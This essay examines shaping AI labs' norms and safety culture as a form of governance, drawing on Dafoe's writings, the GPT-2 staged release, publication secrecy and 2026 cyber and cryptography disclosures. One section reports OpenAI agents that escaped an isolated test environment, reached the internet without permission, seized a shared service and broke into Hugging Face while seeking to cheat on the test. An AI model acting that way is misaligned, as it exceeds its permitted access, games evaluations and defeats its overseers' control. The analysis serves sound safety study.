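# Shaping the norms and safety culture of AI labs as a form of AI governance

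## What Allan Dafoe proposed

AI governance is the set of norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments supply some of these through laws and regulators. Others develop inside the industry, such as researchers' views on what is reckless to publish, or whether an engineer who reports a danger is thanked for it. People who want advanced AI to be developed carefully can try to change these norms directly at the companies and other organisations that develop the most capable models (labs, for short), without waiting for legislation. Norms are harder to enforce than laws, because a company that breaks a law may end up in court, while breaking a norm brings only the sanctions that other people choose to impose, from criticism to the loss of staff, customers or partners.

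Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, gave early reasons for this approach in two texts he wrote at Oxford. Dafoe (2018), *AI Governance*, is a research agenda of about fifty pages for a field that then had very few people. Dafoe (2020), a shorter essay also called *AI Governance*, explains how such research might affect events. Both texts cover topics well beyond labs, including nuclear stability, unemployment and surveillance, and neither contains a worked-out programme for changing lab culture. A reader has to assemble one from passages he wrote for different purposes, some of which concern states rather than companies.

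His background explains some of this. Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduced him in a May podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, as Senior Research Fellow in the International Politics of AI at Oxford and director of the Center for the Governance of AI, a group of almost a dozen people within the university's Future of Humanity Institute. He had previously studied great-power politics and war, and had planned to wait until he had tenure before working on AI. He changed his mind in 2016 because of AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that mastered the board game Go. Around 2021 he left the centre to join DeepMind.

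### The people who build AI

In the agenda, Dafoe separates AI safety, which deals with technical questions of how to build AI, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. The aim of governance is to raise the odds that those people have "the goals, incentives, worldview, time, training, resources, support, and organizational home" they need to act for the benefit of humanity. Much of that list describes a workplace, which managers can affect as well as laws, for example by allowing another month for testing.

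Dafoe motivates the aim with a scenario in which, in a year's time, a leading lab concludes that a big push lasting 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. Nobody knows which abilities will come first, or how hard it will be to make the systems safe. He defines the governance problem as preparing for that moment and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI. A lab in that position might have to make many decisions before outsiders knew there was anything to decide, which is one reason to care about its habits beforehand.

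The most specific link between norms and safety comes in a passage on what he calls the "safety production function". In economics a production function relates the inputs of a process to its output: so much labour and machinery, so many cars. Dafoe asks for the equivalent for safe AI. In a notation that he does not use himself, his candidate inputs are these:

safety = *f*(computing power, money, talent, evaluation time, limits on the deployed system, norms and institutions that favour reporting risks)

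The limits may apply to a system's speed, generality or capability, or to its means of acting on the world. Dafoe gives no form for *f* and no estimates, so the function is a question for research. He also does not explain how the last input works, but money and evaluation time may reveal a flaw, and finding it helps only if whoever finds it tells someone with the power to delay a release. His list of arrangements whose value could depend on the nature of the safety problem includes protection for whistleblowers and a say for AI scientists in decisions.

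How much better norms can achieve depends on how hard safety is, and Dafoe sorts opinions on that question by cost. Optimists think that modest effort, perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of developing a system, will reliably prevent catastrophe. A middle group puts the figure at 10 to 100 per cent, and its members disagree about whether commercial incentives already reward enough safety, will do so after a few accidents have brought lawsuits and regulation, or will never do so. Pessimists think safety will cost more than the system itself and compare the task to a moon landing without a single test launch. Norms can contribute most in the middle of this range, where firms can afford safety but might skimp on it when in a hurry. They matter less if safety is cheap and profitable, because labs will see to it anyway, or if it is close to impossible, because a good reporting culture will hardly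 be enough.

Dafoe adds that safety is easier to govern when it reduces performance only slightly and when a small lead over competitors brings little extra profit or power. When the performance loss and the gains from a lead are both large, he expects that more extreme remedies may be needed.

### What a norm is, and its limits

In a passage on how countries might avoid or end a race to build advanced AI, Dafoe defines norms as involving "a rough mutual understanding about what (observable) actions are unacceptable" and what sanctions will follow. Under this definition, which is narrower than everyday usage, a value that everyone at a lab professes is not a norm until people agree which actions violate it and expect sanctions for violations.

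A norm against releasing untested models has force only if someone can tell whether the testing took place. Dafoe returned to this point in May 2022 in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He argued that rivals will find it harder to build norms of mutual restraint where risky behaviour produces no public signal, or only a noisy one. He suspects that self-deception makes things worse. Organisations may come to see their own conduct as safer than everyone else's, and each may then take more risks in response to what it thinks is recklessness in the others.

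Dafoe's agenda orders forms of cooperation from least to most explicit, starting with norms and moving through agreements (also known as soft law) and treaties to institutions. Norms have the advantage that they can arise without anybody's formal consent. But Dafoe warns that implicit norms "tend to be crude", are often inadequate for that reason, and may even push in the wrong direction. Agreements and treaties can specify what counts as compliance and how to enforce it, but getting them signed takes more cooperation. An institution such as the World Trade Organization adds a bureaucracy that can clear up ambiguous cases, check compliance, and sometimes compel it. International cooperation often starts with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few countries, and consolidates in institutions.

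He also lists conditions that should make cooperation between states more likely. The parties should see a strong common interest and trust one another. They should agree on what compliance means and be able to verify it quickly and in public. Neither side should lose much if the other cheats, or gain much by cheating itself. In 2018 he thought that AI did badly on most of these conditions, with two possible exceptions. The parties might see a common interest if they came to recognize the dangers of an unrestricted race, and they might trust one another, since relations between China and the West were then fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. By 2022 he described China and the West separating their supply chains, commerce and research.

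All of this concerns states, so readers who apply it to labs have to defend that extension themselves. In one respect the ladder is easier for labs to climb, because every lab operates under a government that can turn a norm into a law, whereas states, as Dafoe stresses in the handbook chapter, have no authority above them. The warning about crudeness applies equally to labs. They could all endorse the norm "Do not release dangerous models" while disagreeing about which models are dangerous.

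### How research is supposed to reach decisions

In the 2020 essay, Dafoe says it is not obvious how research on AI governance improves outcomes, and he proposes a two-stage "asset-decision model" to explain it. In the first stage, research produces assets, meaning anything that will help people make important decisions well. Assets include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, and competent advisers with the credibility and connections to be heard. In the second stage, particular people make those decisions, and Dafoe names AI researchers, activists, public intellectuals, chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state. Someone who accepts the model will judge a project by the assets it produces and by whether they can reach the right people in time.

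Dafoe's list of assets does not include norms, but a shared perception of risk comes close to the "mutual understanding" in his definition of a norm. He had already given an example of how such perceptions alter conduct when he told Wiblin and Harris that an arms race needs little more than one side believing that the other thinks it is in one. He therefore urged people to be careful how they talked about an AI arms race.

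In the essay, Dafoe contrasts two views of what research is for. On the product model, its value lies in written answers to specific questions, as the value of COVID-19 vaccine research lies mainly in the vaccine. On the field-building model, which he prefers, most of the value lies in the expertise, contacts and authority that people acquire while doing the research. He estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research, and more than half of the value of AI safety research, lies outside the written product. These are personal guesses without supporting data, and his job was to build the field.

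His historical case is better evidence for the general idea. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control of them. When governments attempted such control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, diplomatic bluff, technical details and the characters of a few individuals. Dafoe predicts that any plan written many years ahead for the international control of AI will almost certainly fail. Experts who have thought the problem through and have trusted access to the people "in the room" may still be useful when the time comes.

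### When the culture of a lab matters most

Dafoe thinks that whether labs deserve most of this effort depends on where the danger comes from. In what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the danger is an AI agent with abilities vastly beyond those of humans, which might emerge from rapid self-improvement and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If this is right, few groups are in a position to build such an agent, and someone inside one of them has a chance to avert disaster just before the system goes into use. The priority is then to find the groups most likely to build it and help them have "the best culture, organization, safety expertise, insights, and infrastructure."

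That conclusion is weaker if AI develops as an ecology of many different systems and services, or as a general purpose technology comparable to steam power or electricity. Serious harm could then occur without anyone being negligent or malicious. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and an exemplary culture at one engine manufacturer would not have prevented any of them. Dafoe calls such dangers structural risks. The larger their share of the total risk, the more the work has to spread across society and draw on social scientists and policymakers as well as AI specialists.

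So the case for concentrating on lab culture depends on a condition that Dafoe does not assert. He gives weight to all the perspectives and recommends a broad portfolio. He also notes that, even on the superintelligence perspective, developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race will have strong reasons to cut corners.

The condition may be stricter than necessary, though. A lab's culture matters because few organisations make the decisions, and that could be true of ordinary AI too. Dafoe himself raised the possibility in 2018 that economies of scale would leave a few firms with most of the value from AI services. A careless release by one of those firms could cause widespread damage through accident or misuse, even without superintelligence. A better culture at any single firm would still not address structural risks.

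### Norm entrepreneurs

Neither Oxford text contains the terms "norm entrepreneur", "publication norm" (a norm about which findings, code or models a lab makes public) or "safety culture" (the shared habits that determine how an organisation handles danger when safety conflicts with speed or profit). The essay does not discuss publication practices. The agenda comes closest to doing so in a short passage on closing off research. Dafoe observes that basic AI research was done openly because researchers wanted recognition and valued scientific openness. He suggests that if the danger comes from close races, leading developers should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading.

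The idea of a norm entrepreneur is older than the field. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, used the term in *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996) for people who set out to change a norm. Many people follow a norm they privately dislike because breaking it alone would hurt them too much. An entrepreneur can use this discontent by publicly committing to change and gathering allies, which makes the old norm easier to defy and the new one more rewarding to follow. Each person who joins makes it easier for the next, so opinion that looked settled can shift quickly.

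The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink developed the idea into a three-stage life cycle in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A norm emerges when entrepreneurs, usually working through an organisation, persuade a critical mass of states to adopt it. It then cascades as more states adopt it for the sake of their reputation and standing, often with little pressure at home. In the last stage, states internalise the norm and follow it from habit, and professional training helps to pass it on. Women's suffrage was one of their main examples. Many norms never reach the tipping point between emergence and cascade, which they found rarely came before a third of states had adopted the norm and also depended on which states those were.

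Labs fit this scheme imperfectly. When only a handful of companies lead, a third of them may be just one or two, and a single important lab that stays out can defeat the norm's purpose. Dafoe comes closest to the idea in the handbook chapter, where he writes that trusted third parties, such as safety organisations, can help articulate norms and standards of safe conduct on which competitors can converge. He adds that these third parties may be able to redirect the pursuit of prestige towards better ends, which resembles the reputational motive that Finnemore and Sikkink saw in a cascade.

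### Views from inside a lab

Dafoe gave an interview in February 2025 to 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that had produced the 2018 podcast. By then he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. His small team tested models for dangerous capabilities, tried to forecast when such capabilities would arrive, and advised on norms, policies and regulation. Its work had led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for managing extreme risks from its most capable models.

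In explaining his move to DeepMind, Dafoe seems to apply the asset-decision model to his own career. He had been informally advising Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, from outside. Inside the company, he could understand the decisions they faced and advise many more of the people who made them. He also argued for strengthening leaders of the right character, meaning people who grasp the stakes, care about safety, and have the competence and wisdom to act on it. He judged Hassabis and Legg to be such people, but they were his superiors, so his judgement is weak evidence of how DeepMind behaves under pressure.

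In the same interview, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours his most serious reason for doubting that good intentions are enough. History is not simply the sum of what people try to do, he said, because the system they are trying to change may counteract their efforts. Technology creates new possibilities, and military and economic competition forces societies to pursue them. His example is Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. The arrangement lasted roughly two centuries and ended soon after American steamships arrived in 1853. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppe could not have made the same choice. A lab's restraint may likewise last only as long as something protects it from less restrained rivals.

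Dafoe also asked how much safety work would have happened anyway. Researchers who worried about advanced AI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Commercial assistants needed something similar to be good products, so without those researchers the method might have come about two years later. He still considers investment in safety a very good bet, but he would direct extra effort to problems that the market will not solve in time, such as models that hide their misalignment from their developers. The same test applies to norms. A norm that labs should search for deception in a model that is selling well might change a good deal, whereas a norm that chatbots should follow their users' instructions would change little because customers already insist on that.

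## Norms about what labs publish and release

Machine learning researchers used to describe a new model in a paper and put the code, and often the model itself, online for anyone to download. Other researchers could then check the results and build on them. By 2019 some people at the labs doubted that this was wise for models that could also help fraudsters or propagandists. To set a more cautious norm, they had to decide which results to hold back, from whom and for how long.

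### Who gains from disclosure

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing a result gives more help to people who want to misuse it or to people who want to stop them.

Publication helps an attacker only if he can use the result and would not have obtained it anyway. A government propaganda agency with its own AI researchers may not need the paper, and a small-time fraudster may not understand it. The people who gain most are between these extremes, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Where that zone lies depends on what the researchers release. Ideas are most useful to expert groups that were already close to the discovery. Code helps less skilled people more, since experts can rewrite it from the paper. The weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, help anyone who cannot afford to train one.

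Defenders also have to be able to use the result, find a remedy and get people to adopt it. This is often easy for software flaws, because a programmer can write a patch within weeks and automatic updates will install it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

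Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that AI misuse is harder to patch than a software flaw, as flaws in physical locks are. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening calls would require surveillance and produce false alarms.

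"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The paper reasons from examples and does not measure harm. It also leaves out the wider benefits of open science, although it mentions that openness lets outsiders see what labs are working on, which anyone trying to enforce a norm needs to know.

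Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and to disregard the argument, which researchers often make, that holding back achieves nothing because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. This is good advice for someone trying to establish a norm, but a group that holds back alone may still achieve very little.

### The staged release of GPT-2

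OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could often continue a prompt for a page or more in coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonations, abusive posts and spam. In May it turned this decision into a policy of staged release, making successively larger versions of the model available.

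| Month in 2019 | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | Share of full size | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Withholds the larger versions for fear of misuse |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Gives selected partners the larger versions to study |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Knows of more than five groups that have replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Has seen no strong evidence of misuse |

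*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's own report on the experiment, explains that the intervals between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. The staff also wanted to set an example, which made them what Sunstein calls norm entrepreneurs. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, quotes an employee who thought that labs had to start changing publication norms while this still looked like a joke, or they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important. The staff had also noticed that a Google team was close to similar results, and they wanted to frame the debate first.

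Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described language researchers' reaction to OpenAI withholding the full model as largely negative. They thought the model was nothing special and suspected a bid for media attention. In a tweet that the technology publisher Packt reprinted, the researcher Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI, "What you are doing is opposite of open." The digital rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that researchers have to consider how people will misuse a model before they release it.

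Shevlane explains why a lab in this position can hardly avoid suspicion. To justify withholding a model, the lab has to say that the model can do something new and dangerous, and academics hear this as a claim to scientific credit. The claim is also usually open to dispute, because AI advances in small steps. GPT-2, for example, applied familiar methods on a larger scale, and one critic joked that it had become dangerous by getting slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text.

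OpenAI could not make anyone else wait. In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a similar model they had trained to write fake news. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because defenders would then have nothing to study. His team still kept its largest version off the internet at first, though it published all the code for training it. The team sent that version to researchers who asked by email, after searching the web for their names.

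In June a student in Germany, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, told him about Russian disinformation campaigns but did not fully convince him. Leahy then heard from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher conceded that releasing the model would do little direct harm, but argued that the norm of caution mattered because labs would need it later for far more dangerous systems. Leahy changed his mind at once. His model turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, so withholding it protected nobody, but his decision is the clearest case in the episode of someone acting for the sake of the norm.

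Other groups were less cooperative. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a full-sized replica of GPT-2 (*OpenGPT-2*), which they estimated cost about $50,000 to train. They stressed that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could do the work. The students had adapted the Grover team's published code, so withholding Grover's weights had done little to stop the capability from spreading. In September, the software company Salesforce released a model slightly larger than GPT-2.

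Google had given both Leahy and the two students free computing time, worth about $43,000 in Leahy's case. One of the students told Shevlane that Google wanted to promote its own AI chips, and that its staff had asked for a quiet release to keep the story out of the press. Google was helping people undercut a norm that a competitor was trying to establish, apparently to sell hardware.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. For about 4 to 7 months, a malicious actor could not have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. Some developers also changed their behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed the experiment in August, shortly before the students' release, nobody had yet made a full-sized version public, and Hugging Face, a language software company, had explicitly adopted a similar approach.

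It is much less clear whether the delay prevented any harm, though OpenAI's partners did learn something from it. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, while admitting that it could not know of every threat. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps the model was never very dangerous. In an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark later compared such forecasts to bets on a financial market, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

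Commercial secrecy explains little about why OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, since it later released the full model. It may explain more about GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an online interface while keeping the weights private. This let OpenAI both watch for misuse and charge customers, so the fact that the practice lasted is poor evidence of a strong norm of withholding models for safety.

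Staged release remains fragile when a developer does intend to publish the weights. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Cheaper computing also makes replication easier every year. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who spent about $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of benchmarks. GPT-2 cost $43,000 to train in 2019.

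### Impact statements at NeurIPS

The machine learning conference NeurIPS had leverage that OpenAI lacked, because researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted at such conferences. In 2020 it required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering harms as well as benefits, but it did not require them to withhold anything.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analysed a sample of 300 statements. They looked at whether authors described good or bad consequences, how specific and certain they were, which areas they mentioned, such as privacy or labour, and what remedies they recommended. Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, assembled all 1,898 statements and compared them by subject, location and type of institution. Both teams measured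 what researchers wrote, so their studies cannot show whether writing a statement led anyone to drop a project or delay a release.

So the rule changed behaviour only in that authors wrote almost two thousand statements, and this lasted just a year before NeurIPS replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021. The obstacles Shevlane identifies include an incentive to avoid controversial topics and the gap between research and its applications. Authors have good reason to be bland about the dangers of their work when they must describe them to the people judging their papers.

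Researchers do not seem to object to pre-publication review in principle. Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at the top conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Dafoe co-wrote. A strong majority thought that machine learning institutions should review research for potential harms before publishing it. But it is easy to support review in a questionnaire, and many of the same people might object if a reviewer delayed their own paper.

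### Secrecy at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, where Dafoe was by then a director, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Other outlets repeated the Financial Times's story, so the only evidence is what those seven people said.

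A six-month delay slows down both rivals and criminals, so the choice of papers is a better guide to the motive than the delay itself. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays the scientists' claim that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A cautious lab might delay a paper on OpenAI's weaknesses until OpenAI had fixed them. It would have much less reason to hide its own poor results, which are useful to customers and of little use to attackers, so commercial interest explains that decision far better.

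DeepMind's secrecy may have made it harder to attract and keep staff. Fortune (2026), citing the research firm Zeki, reported that DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from roughly twelve. Zeki's researchers thought that the publication rules might have made the lab less attractive. Losing staff this way would be a real sanction, but the inference is weak because a quarter of the people who left went to Anthropic and another 14 per cent to OpenAI, which both keep important research private too.

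### Hacking and cryptography in 2026

By 2026 the labs had a stronger reason for restraint than fake news, because their models had become good at hacking. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted group of users. In April it had been the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Turning customers away costs money, which is some evidence of caution, but the complaint about GPT-2, that calling a model dangerous advertises it, also applies here.

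The restriction could not stop competitors from catching up. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. No defenders were active, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face. A lab that keeps the weights can sell access to a model like this and still try to control how people use it, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

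The Chinese lab Moonshot needed another method for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it was going to publish the weights, and it chose to remove material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Secrecy cannot have been the motive, because Moonshot was giving the model away. Still, the reduction was small, and someone with the weights could try to train the missing skills back in.

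Anthropic's decisions about publishing cryptography research fit the questions in Shevlane and Dafoe's paper more closely. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers could solve the problem by withdrawing it, which they did the next day. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies new standards meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that this attack did not break the US standards, but the panel expected the attack to improve.

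Labs have kept other findings secret. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to move to different systems, and the two labs expect to finish their own move only in the first half of 2027. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The warning alone is enough for most defenders, since they have to make the same switch however the attack works.

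Anthropic published its results when no system in wide use was in immediate danger and withheld them when one might be, a pattern that a general policy of commercial secrecy would not produce. Pressure from the state is harder to rule out. In early December The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause, but Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Outsiders cannot tell how much the labs would have withheld on their own initiative.

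The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure and against slowing the research down, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wrote that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If the research stopped, adversaries could still find the flaws, and defenders would no longer be warned about them. The labs' experience supports her, because two of them independently found weaknesses within months.

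It also suggests that secrecy will work only for a while, since a less scrupulous group could make the same discoveries before the rest of the world has switched. Secrecy also does harm in the meantime. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) complains that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Cryptographers trust a system after many people have tried and failed to break it, as the labs acknowledge. Until they can examine these findings, they have to trust the labs' claim that the public faces no immediate threat.

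## Safety culture inside a lab

A lab can withhold a dangerous model or finding only if somebody inside notices the danger and the people in charge act on it. How reliably they do so depends on the lab's safety culture, a term that comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term under an earlier name in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. In *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the "characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which establish that a nuclear plant's safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

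The group divided responsibility between managers, who have to provide rules, training and resources, and staff, who have to use them with a questioning attitude. Its changing view of Chernobyl shows why both matter. At first it mainly blamed the operators, who had broken rules during a safety test. Its revised account, published in 1992, gave more weight to the reactor's design and the organisations behind it. Engineers starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Lithuania, had found in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power instead of reducing it. The designers told other plants and promised changes but had not made them by 1986, and Chernobyl's operators did not know of the danger when they pressed the shutdown button.

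### How a warning travels

For a warning to prevent harm, someone has to notice the problem and report it without fear of punishment, and someone with authority has to be willing to stop work. Afterwards the organisation has to find the cause and change its practice. Researchers who study safe organisations often cite a seaman on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Officers diverted aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended him in a ceremony on deck, which showed the rest of the crew that people who admitted mistakes would be commended.

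In the summer of 2026, several warnings stalled inside OpenAI. The company was measuring how well some of its models could hack with certain safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. In July they escaped it and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show who knew what and when.

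| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle incidents do not learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious traffic | On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
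| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared service | They shut the service down, repair it and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI does not notice |
| 19–20 July | An alert flags unusual use of credentials | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, finds the link to Hugging Face and informs the company |

Someone on the team noticed the problem six weeks before the break-in, but the information did not reach the people who later needed it. According to the technical report, this was partly because such behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team was afraid to speak up. An organisation can encourage its staff to raise concerns and still miss a warning if nobody knows who should receive it.

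On 27 June the on-call staff had a chance to stop the test but advised against it. OpenAI does not explain why. Such decisions are often difficult because colleagues notice the disruption from stopping immediately, while the harm from continuing is uncertain. The fix in early July was too narrow. Responders treated the intrusion as a security flaw, blocked the routes the agents had used, and allowed testing to resume before anyone had worked out why the agents kept trying to get out. The agents found another route within about a day.

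OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When a monitoring system raises one of the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would reverse the default in June, when someone needed a reason to stop the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also paused two weeks of training on models intended for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

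It is harder to tell how far the company has examined its own decisions. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post from the same day says they "should" have. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that the technical report lacked self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture. OpenAI presented the report as covering technical lessons and said its review of how staff respond to such incidents was continuing.

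### Whether culture is enough

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which had far fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. Their leaders put safety first and paid for backup staff and equipment, and their staff trained constantly. When things became hectic, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. If these habits are what prevented accidents, a lab that copied them could run dangerous systems with very few serious failures.

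The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally in some systems, however good the management. These systems have parts that interact in ways nobody can foresee, and they are also so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before people can intervene. An organisation running such a system needs people on the spot who can improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but it also needs strict central control because of the tight coupling, and it cannot fully have both. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

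The Hugging Face incident gives Perrow some support, because the agents escaped through a shared service that was partly a protective measure. It let them fetch software from an internal store so that they would have less contact with the internet. But the system was not very tightly coupled, because OpenAI's staff had weeks to intervene. Better habits could plausibly have prevented this accident, even if Perrow is right that they cannot prevent every one.

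Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Few organisations have had better reasons to be careful. Yet during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at something climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other airfields. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead. Pilots were heading for take-off in nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also doubted that such organisations learn well from near misses, because people who fear blame hide their errors and secrecy stops lessons from spreading.

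Statistical evidence from ordinary workplaces suggests that culture has a modest effect on injuries. Researchers usually measure safety climate, meaning what employees say in surveys about the priority their organisation gives to safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), a meta-analysis by Beus, Payne, Bergman and Arthur, found a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its later injuries, which means climate accounted for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in injuries. The correlation between past injuries and present climate was slightly stronger, at about −0.29, so injuries seem to affect climate at least as much as climate affects injuries. Employees' belief that managers were committed to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other aspect of climate.

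These figures transfer poorly to AI. They come from workplaces where injuries are frequent enough to measure, whereas the accidents that worry Dafoe are rare or have never happened. Even within one industry, a good record on small accidents may be a poor guide to the risk of large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its falling injury rates as evidence that it was managing the risk of explosions. A lab could similarly take its chatbot's low rate of offensive answers as evidence that it is managing the risk of an agent escaping.

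### Criticism from OpenAI's own staff

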